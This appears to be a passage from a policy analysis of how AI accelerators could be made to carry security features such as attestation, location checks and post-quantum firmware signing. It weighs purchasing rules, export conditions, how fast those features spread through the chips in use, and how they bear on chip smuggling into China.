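Other government systems have more time. The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) requires the most important civilian systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

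The order's section on contractors could matter more for accelerators. It gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. If those contractors include large cloud companies, the rule might extend to data centres the government does not own. But NIST's standards permit weaker versions of the algorithms than the NSA does, so an accelerator could satisfy the contractor rule and still be unsuitable for a national security system.

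In guidance dated 23 January 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged civilian agencies to buy only post-quantum products in categories where these are widely available, according to The Quantum Insider's *CISA Issues Federal Buying Guidance for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Like the TPM memo's exception for unavailable technology, this condition gives suppliers little reason to be first to market.

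The Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to all its systems in its *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026). The strategy acknowledges that progress on commercial products depends largely on what suppliers adopt. It predicts that the switch to post-quantum cryptography will be mostly invisible in commercial clouds, where the provider does the work, and slow and costly in complicated weapon systems.

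### What the defence acts add

The annual defence authorisation acts can also set purchasing rules. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to Briefing Papers, a series on procurement law. Under section 1513 of the act, the department must develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it acquires, and apply it to contractors through the purchasing regulations.

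The section covers risks such as tampering and theft, and it lets the department choose the protections. The department could use it to require attestation or encrypted memory in accelerators, but the section does not itself mandate any hardware features.

Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026, so nothing in it yet affects what the department buys. Even if the final text includes the Chip Security Act, that part would bind exporters rather than the department's purchasing staff.

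### How much of the market the government could buy

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Congress has to appropriate the money before the government can spend it, which an authorisation act alone does not do.

The government's share of accelerator purchases is roughly G/(G + P), where G is the government's yearly spending on AI infrastructure and P is that of all other buyers. This estimate assumes that both spend the same fraction of that money on accelerators. The values of P below are also assumptions.

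| Other buyers' yearly spending | Full $46 billion in one year | Full $46 billion over five years | Half approved, over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| $1 trillion | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The lowest figure is close to the Defense Department's estimated 0.4% share of the PC market in 2007, when its TPM rule seems to have had little effect on other buyers. The highest figure would make the government an important customer, though still much smaller than the hyperscalers combined.

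The size of the order may matter more than the share. If half the requested money were spent on servers at $40,000 per accelerator, it would buy 575,000 accelerators. Even a tenth of that, 57,500, is more than the roughly 20,000 that made a new feature worth designing in the earlier illustration.

In that illustration, a supplier who refused would lose the sale, which may not be true while accelerators are scarce. If another customer is waiting to buy the same chips at the same price, turning the government away costs the supplier almost nothing. The government would have more influence if it ordered years ahead, before the supplier had settled the design, or if it ordered when demand was weak.

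### What AI developers have asked for

OpenAI made the most specific public request, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). It asked for accelerators that can prove they are genuine and unaltered, and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator. With a unique key in each chip, a developer could encrypt its weights so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could use them.

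*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to keep users' data and model weights encrypted outside a protected environment. It also considers accelerators that have no such environment of their own, so a developer following it wouldn't have to reject them.

OpenAI presented its list as goals for the industry, and Anthropic's document is a design guide. Neither company said it would refuse accelerators that fell short. Their contracts could include that condition, but the contracts are private. A developer that rents computing power would have to make the demand through a cloud company.

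Nvidia now sells much of what OpenAI described. VentureBeat reports that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and lets customers verify the protection instead of trusting the cloud provider. The older H100 already had a confidential-computing mode, and banks, hospitals and other companies with sensitive data want similar protection, so OpenAI's request probably wasn't the main reason Nvidia built this.

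### Why a buyer would stop there

All these requests are for features that protect the buyer's own models and data. Governments that want to regulate AI have different needs, such as finding smuggled chips or checking how a developer uses its chips. A feature that helps buyers can hinder regulators, and vice versa.

| Feature | Use to the buyer | Use to a regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum-resistant firmware signatures | Keeps out forged firmware | Makes checks built into the firmware harder to remove |
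| Encrypted memory and connections | Protects models and data | None directly; can hide what the chip is doing |
| Signed chip identity | Detects fake or altered chips | Shows that a particular chip answered |
| Location checks | Some help against theft | Can reveal diversion |
| Licence needed to run | Very little, and a risk of shutdown | Can stop unauthorised use |

A buyer wants a feature if its value to them exceeds its price plus the expected cost of any restrictions or failures. Society as a whole gains if the feature's value to the buyer and everyone else combined exceeds that same sum. Suppose a location check on an accelerator is worth $10 to the buyer and $100 to everyone else, has a price of $20, and has an expected cost of $50 from false alarms that disrupt the buyer's work. The total benefit is $110 and the total cost is $70, but the buyer would be $60 worse off and will not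 ask for it.

Government buyers have this problem too, even though they belong to the same state as the regulator. An intelligence agency would not want its accelerators to reveal their location to an outside server, and a military commander would not want a chip that stops working when a licence check fails. If the government required such features to get them into standard products, its own security staff would probably insist on a way to turn them off. Suppliers might then include that option in every chip they sell, so that any owner could disable the features.

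### Whether attestation can serve both

Buyers already want attestation, and a regulator could use the same hardware. A developer can check an accelerator's signed statement before sending it model weights. An inspector could request a new statement from the same chip and check it against an official register. In remote attestation terms, the attester stays the same, and only the verifier and the relying party change.

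The hardware cost is mostly shared, so a regulator wouldn't have to persuade suppliers to design something new. In the formula, suppliers will build a feature that buyers want for v alone, and the regulator gets part of e at little extra cost.

A more serious objection is that buyers and regulators want protection against different attackers. A company that owns its accelerators mainly worries about outsiders and has little reason to pay for protection against its own staff. A regulator has to allow for an owner who wants to cheat and can open the machine. Attestation that meets the company's needs might therefore fail when the owner is the attacker.

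A developer's interests are much closer to a regulator's when it rents accelerators. The developer must then worry about the cloud company's staff, who control the building and the machines. It needs chips that protect their keys from anyone who physically holds the chips, and a regulator needs the same protection to catch a neocloud that lies about its hardware. AI developers that rent a lot of computing power may therefore be the most useful buyers to a regulator, even if they have no interest in regulation.

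Even strong attestation of a chip's firmware would not show a regulator how large a model the chip is training. Checking the workload would also require measurements of the software and someone able to interpret them. A developer could choose to share those measurements with an inspector without revealing its weights, but no buyer's purchasing terms would make it do so. To require it, a regulator would need legal power over the developer or the data centre.

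A neocloud that turns on confidential computing to protect its customers' models can't yet attest those GPUs through Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could presumably combine the two, but it has not announced a date.

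## How fast each lever could reach AI accelerators in use

Once a rule for new accelerators takes effect, how fast the required feature spreads depends mostly on how quickly the stock of accelerators grows. At the current pace, a feature built into every new chip would reach about two-thirds of the computing power in use within a year. PCs with a six-year life would take nearly seven years to reach the same share. But even if two-thirds of all accelerators had a location check, the smuggled ones could all be in the remaining third.

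### The installed-base calculation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. It may have slowed again since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

The formula uses the growth rate of the total in use, not of sales. The two rates match when sales have grown steadily for several years. They were close in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled and new installations grew by a factor of 2.7, according to Epoch AI.

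Growth of 2.5 times a year gives g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92, and a five-year life gives d = 0.2. The table covers the case where every new chip complies from the first day and no chip had the feature before.

| Growth in compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 9 months (latest estimate) | 67% | 89% | 96% | 7 months |
| Doubles every 18 months (growth halves) | 48% | 73% | 86% | 13 months |
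| No growth | 18% | 33% | 45% | 42 months |

The five-year lifespan is uncertain. Epoch AI reports estimates from three years to more than nine and uses five as a midpoint between two studies of failures. In one, 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs ran for an average of 2.9 years between failures. In the other, 268 GPU failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s implied an average of about nine years between failures. Many of those failures were probably repairable, so chips may last longer than either estimate.

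The assumed chip lifetime makes little difference while growth is this fast. Coverage after one year is 71% with a three-year life and 64% with a nine-year life. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all compute even if chips lasted forever.

The choice between counting computing power and counting chips matters more, because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 but rose only about 65% in number, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If chip numbers lagged behind computing power in the same proportion everywhere, coverage would be 58% of chips after one year and 82% after two. These lower figures are the relevant ones for inspectors, who count chips.

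Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provides a rough test of the formula. Hopper chips made up 3% of Nvidia's installed compute in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Given how fast Nvidia's total grew in that period, the formula predicts 64% and 83% for the two later dates. It overshoots mainly because Nvidia kept selling the older A100 through 2023. A rule requiring new silicon would probably face the same delay.

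### The wait before new chips comply

Operators can install software on chips already running, with almost no wait. Firmware takes longer because the chip maker has to write, test and sign it, but chips already shipped can still receive it. PC makers had 13 months to ship Secure Boot, including the time to change default settings across whole product lines. Six to twelve months seems a reasonable guess for accelerator firmware.

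New silicon takes much longer. Chip makers seldom publish how long a design takes, but their release dates give some idea. Epoch AI dates Nvidia's first Hopper sales to the third quarter of 2022 and its first Blackwell sales to the fourth quarter of 2024. Rubin, the next generation, was shipping by autumn 2026, so new generations arrive about every two years.

The wait also depends on how long before launch designers stop adding features. If this freeze comes F months before the first shipments and a new generation arrives every G months, a requirement announced today will first appear between F and F + G months from now. With F = 18 and G = 24, the wait is 18 to 42 months, or 30 on average. The 18 months is an assumption, but Caliptra's history fits it. Version 1.0 came out in February 2024, and 34 months later there is still no public confirmation of an accelerator that contains it.

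Even after a design is finished, manufacturing limits how soon the chip can be in use. Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks to make the processor silicon and another three months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre.

An exemption for existing models would reduce coverage less than it did for servers, because accelerator models go out of date quickly. A year after the first Blackwell sales, Hopper chips made up only about 8% of the Nvidia accelerators sold, based on Epoch AI's estimates. If compliant models replaced exempt ones at a steady rate over a year, coverage would be 40% after one year and 80% after two, compared with 67% and 89% without the exemption.

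### A total for each lever

The next table combines the wait, the growth of the fleet, and three months for installation. It counts months from the end of December 2026 and assumes that Congress passes the Chip Security Act by then, with the deadlines in the March committee text. "In scope" means the compute that the lever covers, which is always less than the world's total.

| Lever | New chips comply after | Half of compute in scope | 90% in scope | 90% if growth halves |
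| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's requirement, whole fleets | 3 | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Nvidia's requirement, new purchases only | 3 | 13 | 31 | 48 |
| Export condition, basic mechanism | 12 | 22 | 40 | 57 |
| Export condition, stronger mechanism | Up to 48 | Up to 58 | Up to 76 | Up to 93 |
| Hyperscaler specification, new silicon | 18–42 | 35–59 | 52–76 | 69–93 |
| Government purchase, CNSA 2.0 | 0–24 | 10–34 | 28–52 | 45–69 |

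Some of these entries are more certain than others. Nvidia has not announced a notice period, so the three months in the first two rows is a guess. The estimate in the first row also depends on operators finishing the software installation within three months of the start date. The stronger export mechanism may never become compulsory. If it does, the estimate in its row depends on chip makers using the lead time to prepare their designs.

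The hyperscaler row gives the wait for a feature that a buyer requests now, including a year for older models to drop out of production. The wait for Caliptra would be shorter if some accelerators due in 2027 already include it.

For government purchases, the fast end of the range holds only if a compliant accelerator is on sale on 1 January 2027, which no supplier has promised. The slow end is based on January 2029, when NIAP will stop adding products to its approved list if they fail the new standard. If Congress funds the $46 billion request, the government's fleet may grow much faster than the world's, and compliant chips would make up most of it sooner.

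Whether Nvidia covers whole fleets or only new purchases affects the timing more than any other single decision. Coverage would reach 90% in mid-2027 with whole fleets, but not until about mid-2029 with only new purchases.

The levers also differ in how much compute they could reach. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. An export condition would therefore mostly affect the remaining 18% or so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companes just over 5%. Everyone else owns less than a quarter, so Nvidia's requirement for non-US neoclouds covers less than that.

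A specification shared by all five hyperscalers would eventually cover nearly four times as much compute as an export condition. Agreement among five rivals would be difficult, but Google alone could cover about a quarter of the world's compute. An export condition's scope is narrow partly by design, because the chips it covers include those most exposed to diversion on their way abroad.

### Where the comparison with PCs holds

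A mandate for accelerators needs cooperation from fewer companies than one for PCs. Epoch AI tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and finds that they account for the large majority of AI compute. A few buyers take most of the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that a single manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all of them. PCs had no comparable manufacturer, but none of the current levers works through this company, which builds what its customers design.

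Growth helps even more. PC shipments have been shrinking, while most accelerators that will be running in 2029 do not exist yet.

Other differences work against a mandate. Microsoft could reach nearly every PC maker through Windows, but no company has similar reach across accelerator makers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of compute at over 60%, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves. Nvidia's rules don't apply to Google's TPUs, so pressure to add a feature to them could come only from the law or Google's cloud customers.

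Huawei is beyond the reach of all four levers. According to Epoch AI, it has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei's AI chips from the third quarter of 2025 together had about a tenth of the computing power of just the B300s Nvidia sold that quarter. If American chips became harder to use without reporting their location, some buyers would have more reason to choose Huawei, but Huawei could not replace many of those chips soon.

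Old chips also stay useful. Nvidia's A100 first shipped in 2020. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of research papers, counted 15,327 mentions of it, about the same as a year earlier, and 9,823 of the newer H100 and H200. Papers lag behind purchases, and academics use older hardware than AI companies do, so these counts probably overstate the A100's share of chips in use.

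Fast growth makes old chips a smaller share of the total without removing them. With a five-year average life, about two-thirds of the chips bought before a rule would still be running two years later, when coverage had reached 89%. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had compute equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates it would have about 50 million by the end of 2026. If a rule on new chips began then, some 34 million H100-equivalents of older hardware would still be outside it at the end of 2028, more than the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

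### Owners who want the feature to fail

The installed-base formula leaves out the biggest difference between PCs and AI accelerators, which is how the security feature affects the device's owner. Most PC owners gain a little from a TPM or Secure Boot, and most of the rest don't notice it. But someone who has smuggled an accelerator into China loses the chip's value, and perhaps their freedom, if its location check works.

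Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

Let m be the smuggled share of all compute, h the coverage among lawful owners and q the coverage among smuggled chips. Total coverage is then

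c = (1 − m)h + mq.

If 3% of chips are smuggled (m = 3%), a rule that covers every lawful chip and no smuggled ones still reaches 97% of all chips. A regulator who saw only that total could not tell that the rule had missed every smuggled chip. The relevant quantity for smuggling is q, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

Inspections can have the same gap. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If both numbers are right, Nvidia had found 63% of the GPUs, and export enforcers would need to establish where the other 50,000 were. The difference does not prove smuggling, which Megaspeed denies.

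Smugglers who cannot defeat the check can still buy older chips that lack it. If 18% of the older hardware still running at the end of 2028 were outside the United States and China, that share would equal about 6 million H100-equivalents, or nine times what smugglers are thought to have moved by the end of 2025. Payment cards had a similar weakness at shops that had not upgraded.

But smugglers seem to prefer new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025, although Nvidia had only begun selling them in late 2024. A rule on new chips would therefore cover many of the chips smugglers want. Pushing smugglers towards older hardware would also make their computing power more expensive.

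Even an unreliable check could catch large operations because they send many shipments. If each shipment had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm that investigators followed up, a smuggler would have only a 35% chance of getting ten through unnoticed (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Two large cases, involving Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. This supports CSET's view that location checks are useful mainly for generating leads. The calculation fails if a smuggler learns a method that defeats the check every time, because the shipments are then no longer independent.

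Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected now, so any improvement in detection is hard to measure. Epoch AI assumes in its model that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a location system found twice as many missing chips as before, the cause could be better detection or more smuggling.

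Customs records provide evidence of diversion that doesn't depend on the owner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers can't easily alter both countries' records, even if they can remove software from a server. The comparison does not identify individual chips, so it works best as a check on whether diversion is rising or falling.

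High coverage is more informative when the accelerators' owners are known companies with much to lose. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from hyperscalers and a few other cloud companies. If those providers reported that 90% of their accelerators supported attestation, a regulator could reasonably believe them and start using attestation.

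Against smugglers, what happens when an owner removes a feature matters more than how many chips have it. A licence check like the one Representative Foster has proposed would be harder to escape than a location check, because an owner who broke it would also have to make the chip run without it. Preventing that requires protection deep in the firmware or the silicon. Protection in the silicon would take at least as long to reach accelerators in use as a hyperscaler's specification. The software checks that could spread by mid-2027 are the easiest for an unwilling owner to remove.
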